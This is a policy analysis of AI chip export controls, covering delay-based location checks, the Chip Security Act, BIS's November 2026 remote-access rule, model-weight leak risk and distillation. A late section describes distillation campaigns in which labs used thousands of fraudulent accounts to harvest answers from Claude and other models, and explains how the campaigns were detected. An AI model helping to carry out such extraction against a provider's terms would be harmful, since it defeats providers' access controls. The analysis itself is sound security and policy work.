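Satellite positioning is far more precise, but GPS signals often can't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still near each other. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, though the check doesn't reveal where the group is.

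### What the cost estimates include

IAPS estimates that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It prices only the landmark servers, at $1,500–3,000 each to install and $2,000–6,500 each per year to run, and calls these figures extremely tentative. It expects the system to need several dozen servers at most. Fifty would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, so the total would stay under $1 million at most of those prices but leave little for other costs.

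A later IAPS estimate is much higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) reports it as 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers rented from Google, so the real system might also be able to rent servers instead of buying them.

Tracking a million chips remotely costs at least as much as Grunewald's programme of visits, on the higher estimate. Remote checks become cheaper than visits at larger scale because landmarks can check more chips without more buildings or staff. Visits for ten million chips would cost $25 million a year at the same rate, while the server bill would hardly change. The two methods cost the same somewhere between one and five million chips. That point would be higher if data centres keep growing and visits get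 cheaper per chip, as they might.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that remote pinging is more cost-effective than physical inspection and better able to keep up as the number of chips grows. It also says the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the method has serious shortcomings, which other researchers have tended to neglect.

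None of the server estimates includes the cost of staff to follow up suspicious results. Suppose a million chips sit at 1,000 sites, and slow connections make 5% of the sites look suspicious each month. Visiting them would take 50 inspections a month, not far below the 70 in Grunewald's programme, which doesn't use pinging. Video calls could clear some of these sites, but counting only the servers would still greatly overstate the savings from a system with many false alarms.

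The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten more BIS employees at an average of $240,000 each a year. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The figure doesn't include the cost of running a network of landmarks.

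CBO has not estimated what tracking would cost companies. It does say that private costs would stay below $214 million a year, but that figure is the legal threshold above which CBO must report that a bill places a large burden on business. Here the threshold applies only to the costs of companies that don't need an export licence but would have to answer BIS's questions. The law doesn't count licence conditions, including tracking, as a burden because nobody is entitled to a licence.

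Even so, tracking would not have to prevent much smuggling to be worthwhile. A single shipment that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 was worth about as much as the highest estimate of the cost of running landmark servers for a year.

The biggest savings could come from lifting other restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that a blanket ban has to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, which costs American companies sales in all of them. IAPS thinks tracking could reduce the need for such bans, and Grunewald suggests exempting some audited exports from licensing. The United States would then lose fewer lawful sales, and those losses probably cost far more than any inspection system would. But CBO expects the bill now before Congress to lead to more licence refusals, in which case tracking would add to the cost of the existing controls,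 at least at first.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require tracking or inspection of advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that such chips have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether they have been diverted. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that manufacturers would also have to pass on credible information about diversion.

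The bill doesn't require pinging. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections, company statements and location signals would all be possible. The committee's text also requires only what is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Companies therefore wouldn't have to redesign their chips, but the Commerce Department could choose a weak method. If the department required only signed statements, the law would cost very little and probably catch very few smugglers.

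Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act asks for "periodic" inspections without saying they should be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible because a dishonest owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. She also thinks a year is too long to wait. The original bill allowed 180 days, which some critics called unrealistic because major changes to chip designs take two or three years. But IAPS estimates that existing chips could be ready in as little as six months.

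CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides which to require. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for recording where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. Without that record, a landmark could show that a chip was in Malaysia but not whether it was supposed to be there.

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Act and two other measures on sales to China in the annual defence authorisation bill. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland cited unnamed people who said that the three measures had changed very little and that the full text could appear within days. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

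### Can it be done?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, said in November that the reaction of Nvidia's staff in technical discussions with him was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

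Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is better evidence than Foster's memory. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data from the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia has used network delays to estimate where its chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that updating the firmware, or built-in software, would be enough for chips that lack the necessary software.

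Tracking chips after sale therefore seems feasible, at least when their owners cooperate. It is untested on owners who don't, because Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for managing data centres and customers could choose whether to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling for that reason. The new requirement partly addresses this, but Nvidia has given no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Its cryptographic proof of identity works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, which excludes the H100 and H200, although the demonstration that Transformer describes suggests that older chips could provide one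 too.

Nvidia would also be checking its own customers. CSET recommends that an independent organisation approved by BIS run the system instead, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### Chips that don't answer

Delay-based checks only work when a chip can reply to a landmark. Avellar says they provide little information during shipping and storage. They also can't locate machines that some lawful owners keep off the internet for security. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, says owners of offline data centres could have on-site audits instead.

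This is a reasonable answer for a known data centre, but it doesn't help with chips nobody can find, such as the 50,000 missing from Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive said in November that the company had studied Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware, but a count at those sites would miss any chips held elsewhere.

A chip's failure to report its location can still help officials detect smuggling if there is a deadline for reporting. A rule could, for example, give buyers 90 days after delivery to connect their chips or show them to an inspector. A company with thousands of chips unaccounted for would then attract attention within months, before it had bought several more shipments. Officials would probably detect most smuggled chips through missed deadlines rather than through a signal from a place like Shanghai.

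Some owners will try to deceive the system. IAPS expects even an imperfect check to deter companies that badly want to avoid being caught, and probably many shell companies too, because they would have to constantly fake a believable location. It doesn't expect the check to stop a determined government every time. Ansari argues that hardware used for such checks should reliably show signs of tampering, which is more realistic than making tampering impossible.

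### Foreign buyers

Overseas customers may not want chips that report to an American company or government. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products, and Nvidia worries that tracking would make foreign buyers trust it less. Transformer says some of those buyers might turn to Huawei. Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that the Act could do more harm than good, and notes that it came just as Washington was negotiating AI deals with individual countries.

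Supporters reply that a delay-based check reveals only a rough location and none of the data on the chip. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes a clause under which the Act does not require a kill switch or a "geofencing" mechanism that would hinder a chip outside approved areas.

These answers are good for pinging but weaker for Fleet Intelligence. Jacobs reports that Nvidia's software also records how heavily customers use their chips, how much power the chips draw and how the servers are set up. A foreign cloud company could reasonably accept a location check but object to sending Nvidia all of that. The program is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects. A separate tool that only answered pings from landmarks would remove much of the problem. Huawei's chips also remain well behind Nvidia's, so few buyers with a choice are likely to switch over location checks alone.

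### Finding a chip doesn't stop anyone using it

Nvidia says its software cannot switch off a chip. If a landmark shows that a server has probably reached China, the new owner can still use it, and American officials cannot retrieve it. IAPS discusses chips that would slow down or stop working when they couldn't confirm their location. This would make tracking much more powerful, but it is also what foreign buyers fear most, and the Act avoids requiring it.

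Tracking therefore works mainly by making a buyer's next shipment harder to get. BIS can investigate the buyer and tell sellers to stop supplying it. That threat does little to deter a front company created for a single order, because its owners may have disappeared before the first check.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A server in Malaysia can respond to every location check on time while a company in Shanghai rents all of the server's computing power.

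## What changes when computing power is rented instead of shipped?

An exporter can inspect a shipment once, before it leaves, but a rental needs checking for as long as it lasts. Customers come and go, companies change owners, and a customer that first rented computing power to run an online shop may later use it to train AI models.

A check made on the day of sale goes out of date even if customers change slowly. Suppose a data centre has 40 customers, and each has a 5% chance per year of changing in a way that matters, such as being bought by a Chinese company. The chance that at least one changes within a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the operator reviews every customer each quarter for five years, it does 800 reviews, while the exporter who sold the chips checked one buyer.

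A Chinese developer that wants 3,000 chips could also split its demand by renting 750 from each of four operators, or have a Singaporean company rent all of them on its behalf. Smugglers use front companies too, but they still have to get heavy servers past customs, while a front company that rents needs little more than a bank account and a password.

On the other hand, missing a forbidden rental does less lasting damage than missing a smuggled chip. A smuggled chip can run for years in a building that no American inspector will enter, whereas a data centre can end a rental by closing an account. Suppose a forbidden rental starts at a random time between quarterly reviews, and each review has a 50% chance of catching it. The rental lasts four and a half months on average, which is 7.5% of a chip's working life if chips last five years. This somewhat overstates the advantage of rental controls,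 because the customer keeps any model it trained in those months and can try again under another name. Still, a government can miss many more rentals than shipments of the same size before the damage is equal.

### How much computing did Chinese companies rent abroad?

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies could rent capacity abroad before November 2026, but the legal position was unclear. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters to get a licence for chips meant for companies with Chinese parents, even outside China. BIS also told legitimate data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they did not have to stop ongoing activity.

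Nobody has published a reliable count of rented chips, but ChinaTalk's analysis of China's computing power implies a rough one. It estimates that smuggled chips amount to 452,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a quarter of the total without rented computing and about a sixth with it. Those shares imply that Chinese companies were renting roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because the shares are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1 million, and the true range must be wider because this is one analysis of something that operators rarely disclose. If the estimate is roughly right, renting supplied about twice as much computing as smuggling did, and about as much as all of China's own chips.

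Data centre operators and cloud companies know who pays them and for how many chips, while chip sellers know what they delivered but not who uses them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures would show how much computing power Malaysia hosts, but not who rents it.

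### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal covered American companies and the foreign firms that resell their services. It would have placed no duties on a Malaysian company renting out its own servers in Johor.

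The House of Representatives passed a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill would extend export control law to remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for it, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra authority. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

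This history gives opponents of the rule a legal argument. BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A company fighting a penalty could ask why BIS can now act without the legislation it once wanted.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

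The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale take this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about issuing it. Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

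Under the main clause, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad, whether in Frankfurt or Johor, if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. BIS will review applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may keep their access.

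That limit equals about 760 H100s, or 380 chips with twice the H100's TPP. An operator can't stay under it by spreading one customer's chips across several buildings, because capacity in "linked data centers" counts together if a network lets the sites work as a single pool, according to Holland & Knight.

The words "to or for" also cover intermediaries. If an exporter has reason to know that a Singaporean customer is training models for a Chinese company, helping to train them, or supplying the Chinese company with models, that customer's computing counts too. A supplier also can't avoid the controls by building American chips into a foreign-made server. BIS normally ignores American content below a certain share of a foreign product's value, but it does not apply that allowance here.

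Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability. Exporters must ask foreign data centres about their customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight say that if the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Jones Day and National Law Review describe the lack of an answer as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. The difference would matter to an exporter who could establish the customers' identities some other way. For most exporters, either reading means they need a licence to supply chips to an operator who won't answer.

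The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts supplying a Chinese customer above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though the hardware hasn't moved. Exporters who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance. BIS can claim authority over such cases because American rules treat a change of user or use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. WilmerHale's doubts about the rule's legal basis are largely about whether renting out computing power counts as such a transfer.

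Operators who were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those who continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can continue under the old terms if they arrive within 30 days.

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. BIS considers these less dangerous than other AI. The exception holds only if the software is designed and used exclusively for recommendations, and somebody has to file an online report to claim it. A video company that also trains a chatbot on the chips it uses for recommendations doesn't qualify. This may be the hardest part of the rule to police, because the operator has to know what the customer's programs do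 as well as who the customer is. Many customers rent whole servers so that nobody else can see what they run.

### The new destinations, and the Emirates

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. The exemption for American companies also covers their foreign subsidiaries, if the exporter files reports.

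Law firms have described the United Arab Emirates' position differently. Holland & Knight list it alongside these five as subject to a new requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster mention only five additional countries, as does the official text in its list of added destinations. Morrison Foerster also say the rule restores older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

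The 2023 rule explains the discrepancy. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) names the Emirates among the countries in those groups for which BIS began requiring licences that year. Buyers there could normally expect approval unless they had a parent in China or another D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced that list with a worldwide requirement, and the November rule restores the list. So an exporter needs a licence for the Emirates because of the 2023 requirement, not because the Emirates are a sixth new destination. The exemption for an American cloud company's site in Malaysia may not apply to its site in Abu Dhabi.

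### How much fits under the limit?

A Chinese company can still rent a useful amount of computing power without anyone needing a licence. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so a developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,500 in total. It could use them to run finished models for customers, since each site can answer requests on its own, but it couldn't easily train one large model on all of them, because joining them would make the sites "linked".

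The limit also seems to apply to capacity at any one moment, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A customer renting 5,000 H100s for a week would exceed it, while one renting 750 for a year would not, despite getting nearly eight times as much computing. A steady 750 chips would be poorly suited to training a leading model but adequate for training a smaller one or running many experiments.

It is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. National Law Review describes it as applying to computing provided to "a company" with a Chinese parent, while Holland & Knight writes of "companies". If each customer has its own allowance, one data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, but if they all share one allowance, it could serve only one of them at that level. BIS's summary of the clause uses the singular for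 the new control and the plural for later changes of use.

BIS says its 2023 control already covered some renting, which closes part of this gap. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies that control to chips destined for a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. The 2023 control has no 12 million TPP allowance, so a site with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 of them to a Shanghai company is below the new limit but would fall under the 2023 control. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 control, as it now reads it, to report themselves. Many of them thought they were obeying the law, so few may report quickly.

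Renting chips inside the United States appears to be a larger gap. The new control applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, and a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without either happening. The November rule apparently doesn't cover this case, though the 2024 proposal for customer checks would have.

Splitting rentals becomes laborious on a large scale. To keep renting 900,000 H100-equivalents in lots of 760, Chinese companies would need almost 1,200 separate arrangements. One determined developer could manage ten or twenty, but the industry probably couldn't replace all the capacity it had rented.

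### Who does the checking?

Most of the daily work falls on companies, many of them foreign.

| Who | Main tasks | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporters and server makers | Ask data centres about their customers, keep the answers, warn buyers about later changes | Who uses the chips after the sale |
| Data centre operators | Find out who owns and controls each customer, obtain a licence before exceeding the limit | Who is behind an intermediary, what a customer is running |
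| BIS | Decide on licences, investigate, watch for countries that tolerate evasion | Records that foreign companies keep to themselves |

This arrangement was emerging before November. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), published in February, already placed data centres, their customers and their suppliers "on the front lines of national security laws". It describes customer checks as a condition of access to American chips. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, also relied on buyers' checks and required them to be "rigorous". The November rule makes the exporter partly responsible for ensuring that such checks happen.

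Lenders may also do some of the checking. The law firms describe no duties for them, but a data centre that can't buy new chips may struggle to repay its loan, which gives the bank a reason to check the data centre's customers. Banks can make customer lists a condition of the loan and withhold money until they get them. The lender to the Shanghai data centre with the smuggled GB300 rack recorded the rack's serial number and made the loan anyway, so lenders are useful only when American rules threaten their repayment.

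Companies can't do all of BIS's work for it. The agency still has to decide on the applications that arrive before 17 February, and its licensing staff has barely grown since 2013. Its investigators also have to find operators who give false answers. Exporters can pass on suspicions, but they can't compel a company in Jakarta to show its records.

### Can cloud companies be cheap monitors?

Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could help governments oversee AI by keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, cutting them off. The companies already have much of the information they would need, because they have to record who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long in order to bill accurately. Without reading a customer's data, a cloud company can usually see that the customer has kept a thousand chips busy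 for a month.

Checking who owns a customer costs little compared with the revenue from that customer. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, 760 H100s bring in about $13 million a year. A $20,000 investigation of the customer's owners would be 0.15% of that. Only customers near the limit would need such a thorough check, so a cloud company with thousands of small accounts wouldn't have to investigate most of them.

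But the same $13 million gives the operator a reason not to check its customers too closely. If a Singaporean customer pays on time and has its paperwork in order, the operator would lose a good account by finding out that the customer's money comes from Shanghai. An operator whose largest tenant is Chinese could lose most of its income. Strict operators also risk losing customers to lenient ones.

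The rule counters this by making an operator's supply of new chips depend on its answers. That should work on a company that plans to keep expanding, because losing access to the next generation of chips would hurt it more than losing one tenant. It should work less well on an operator with a full building, a long contract with one customer and no plans to grow. Exporters also have mixed incentives, since a chip seller wants to keep the sale and may accept a plausible answer without testing it.

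Large American cloud companies are probably the best monitors available. They have legal departments and much other business to protect, and BIS can fine them. Their exemption in the five new destinations will tend to steer chips towards them, so BIS would have fewer, more dependable companies to supervise. The exemption removes only the destination requirement, and the 12 million TPP limit still applies to their foreign sites. A Malaysian competitor will see this as favouritism, with some justification, and Washington needs Malaysia's help to catch smugglers.

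### Does the rule close the route?

The best argument for the rule is the amount of computing power involved. If Chinese companies were renting close to 900,000 H100-equivalents, rentals were their largest lawful source of American chips, with about twice the computing power of the chips they had imported legally. Cutting rentals by even half would matter more than cutting smuggling by half. The largest rentals are also the easiest to find, because few operators can provide tens of thousands of chips, and those that can need a steady supply of new ones.

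Supporters also point out that a data centre can cut off a rented chip at once, but the operator decides whether to do so. If an operator in Thailand refuses, BIS can threaten it with the loss of future chips, put it on the Entity List or press the Thai government to act. All of these take time, so a rental that a cooperative operator could end in an afternoon may continue for months.

Renting and smuggling also serve the same demand. National Law Review in effect asks why anyone would have smuggled chips into China when they could apparently sell the computing lawfully from a nearby country. Many people smuggled them anyway, and more may do so now that the lawful option is gone. Some of the computing that the rule prevents in Malaysian data centres may therefore move to smuggled servers in Shanghai, where nobody can cut it off. BIS can limit this by granting licences to Chinese customers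 whose work seems harmless. It is already willing to consider allowing sales of H200s to China itself, and an H200 in Johor is much easier to take back than one in Shanghai.

A data centre that doesn't want to show its customer list to an American supplier could buy Huawei chips, and its Chinese tenants might welcome that. Operators may also resent the paperwork enough to prefer a weaker chip without it. Few can switch soon, because China needs most of Huawei's chips at home, but the risk grows as Huawei improves.

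The number of operators that apply over the next few months matters a great deal, because their applications should give BIS its first official figures on large Chinese rentals abroad, at least from operators willing to disclose them. If only a handful apply by 17 February, either Chinese customers have left or moved below the limit, or many operators have decided that BIS is unlikely to investigate.

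## Why are copied files harder to control than chips?

A data centre that rents out chips can take them back by closing the customer's account, but the owner of a copied file can't retrieve the copy and may not notice the copying, because the original is still there. AI models are therefore harder to restrict than chips. How much harder depends on whether a rival gets the model itself or only its answers.

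### Five costs that digital technology lowers

*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019), a review of research on digital markets, describes five costs that fall when people store information as bits: the costs of searching for it, copying it, transporting it, tracking who uses it and verifying whether those users are trustworthy. The first three reductions mostly help people who want to get around a control, while the last two can help those who enforce it.

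| Cost | How a lower cost helps an evader | How it helps an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding a seller or a file takes minutes | Investigators can search the same listings |
| Replication | One copy can supply everyone | Hardly at all |
| Transport | A copy crosses borders without passing customs | Hardly at all |
| Tracking | Hardly at all | Online services can record who used them, when and how much |
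| Verification | A fraudulent account can look respectable | Services can check customers and share warnings |

Copying matters most for model weights, because someone who shares a file still has it and can share it again, while a smuggler who sells a chip no longer has it. Goldfarb and Tucker point out that anyone can reproduce bits at almost no cost unless someone makes a legal or technical effort to stop them.

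File downloads are easier to track than chips. Many web servers record activity automatically and keep the data unless the company decides to delete it, while tracking a chip after delivery requires a special system.

Goldfarb and Tucker find that the internet undermines national rules, as early writers worried it would, when those rules don't reach the online world, but that rules which do reach it can have substantial effects. For example, when China blocked Wikipedia in October 2005, contributors outside the country wrote less because they had lost part of their audience. The block could have this effect without stopping every determined reader. Governments can generally do more about a service that somebody has to keep running than about a file on a private hard drive.

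Most studies found that free copying reduced music sales. Spotify later displaced some of that copying by offering a convenient legal alternative. That success is less encouraging for export controls, because a government can't offer a rival legal access to a model it wants to keep from that rival.

### One leak is enough

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. That much data fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Closed models may be larger, but their developers rarely publish the size.

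A terabyte is still big enough to help defenders somewhat. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the server holding the weights to one megabit per second, sending the file would take about three months, which is a long time for a thief to go unnoticed.

A leak of model weights can't be reliably undone. Barnett explains that ordinary training creates many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A developer could delete all of them and still be unable to prove it to another government. If only a small group had received the leaked weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Officials looking for smuggled chips, by contrast, have physical objects to count.

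Chip losses also grow in proportion to the amount smuggled, unlike losses from copied files. If smugglers obtain 3% of the chips that a control covers, the other 97% are still out of reach, and halving the smuggling would halve the loss.

Now suppose five organisations hold a model's weights: the developer, two cloud companies and two government customers. Each has a 3% chance per year of leaking the file. The chance that none of them leaks it in three years is:

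0.97¹⁵ ≈ 63%

So there is a 37% chance that the rival gets the whole model, even though each holder has only a 3% chance of a leak in any given year. To lower the overall risk to 5%, every holder would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.34%, roughly a ninth of the original. Having two holders instead of five would lower the overall risk to 17%.

This calculation assumes that leaks are independent, which they probably aren't. The five organisations may use the same security software or face the same foreign intelligence service. If they all leaked in the same years, the chance of no leak in three years would be 0.97³, or 91%. But attackers have more reason to look for a weakness that all five share, so the annual risk could be higher than 3%.

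The first successful theft of a file of model weights does nearly all the damage, so Becker's argument for tolerating some crime doesn't work well here. Heavy spending on security can be justified before a leak, but it is almost useless once the weights are public.

A stolen model becomes outdated, though, so the five holders only need to protect the file until the rival would have had an equally good model anyway. If that would take a year, they have about an 86% chance of succeeding.

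Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, according to Barnett, but only a few to run. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, which means two standard eight-chip servers. A smuggler could deliver both servers in a single van. Serving tens of millions of people would take far more chips, so chip controls still limit how widely a country can use a stolen model. They do much less to stop a small team that wants to use it for one dangerous purpose. Even so, a leaked model is easier to contain than the encryption programs of the 1990s, because those ran on any personal computer.

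### The control that BIS never enforced

The January 2025 control on closed model weights (4E091) applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about what 8,000 H100s could perform in a year at 40% of their top speed. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

BIS abandoned the control in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight reports that BIS formally removed the classification in November 2026, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights.

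A licence requirement wouldn't have stopped theft. It would mainly have affected developers that wanted to keep copies of their models in foreign data centres, perhaps to serve local customers faster. The requirement could still have been useful, because every additional site is another place from which the weights might leak. It would also have been fairly cheap to supervise, since only a handful of companies train such models and they already guard the weights for commercial reasons.

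Without 4E091, companies protect their files mainly for those commercial reasons, backed by criminal law. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade secret theft. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China's ruling party, says he took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working as technology chief of a Chinese start-up. The conviction may deter other employees, but it doesn't show how many copies of those files exist.

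### What published models leave to protect

The control's exemption for open weights was practical, because a licence requirement cannot restrict access to a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

The exemption also limited what 4E091 could achieve. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best closed one, protecting the closed one preserves only its lead. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap may be much bigger for particular skills. If the estimate is still roughly right, someone who steals a new closed model gets it about three months before an open-weight model matches it.

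A short lag makes each model easier to protect while protection still matters. In the example, the five holders have about a 96% chance of going three months without a leak. But a short lag also makes protecting each one less valuable, and the work starts again with every new model. With four releases a year, the chance that at least one model leaks while it is still ahead is again about 14%.

If the United States restricted American open-weight releases to try to widen the gap, developers in other countries would probably switch to Chinese models. Several of the leading open models are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi series, and American export rules can't stop Chinese developers from publishing their own work.

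Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If that is correct, a government worried about a model has to act before its release, when it may not yet know how dangerous the model is.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival that can't get a model's weights can still use distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong "teacher" model and training a "student" model on the answers. The method is common and lawful in itself, and AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model in violation of the terms of service, often through fraudulent accounts.

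Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic, an American developer that doesn't sell access in China, counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That is only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar questions aimed at one narrow skill. Cheap tracking helps the enforcer here because a company that can compare all its accounts can spot a campaign even when no single account looks suspicious.

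The numbers in the company's September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives counts for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
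| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

At its peak, the activity attributed to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Each account averaged about one exchange every 100 seconds. The increase since February may mean that distillation grew, that Anthropic got better at detecting it, or both. Similarly, an increase in smuggling prosecutions could reflect more smuggling, better detection, or both.

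Other American developers have made similar accusations. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models, and said that such attacks didn't come only from China. On 30 September, OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked related activity to more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

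Three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on 8 September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's report.

The accusers haven't published the server logs or account records that would let outsiders check these counts. Anthropic says it identified the labs in February with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Anthropic campaigns for export controls and competes with the labs it accuses. Several companies and the government have made similar claims, so large-scale distillation very probably happened, but the totals depend on which exchanges each company counts.

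### How much ability does distillation transfer?

A small number of good answers from one model can help train another. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone with a copy of the examples can train another model without sending OpenAI any new questions.

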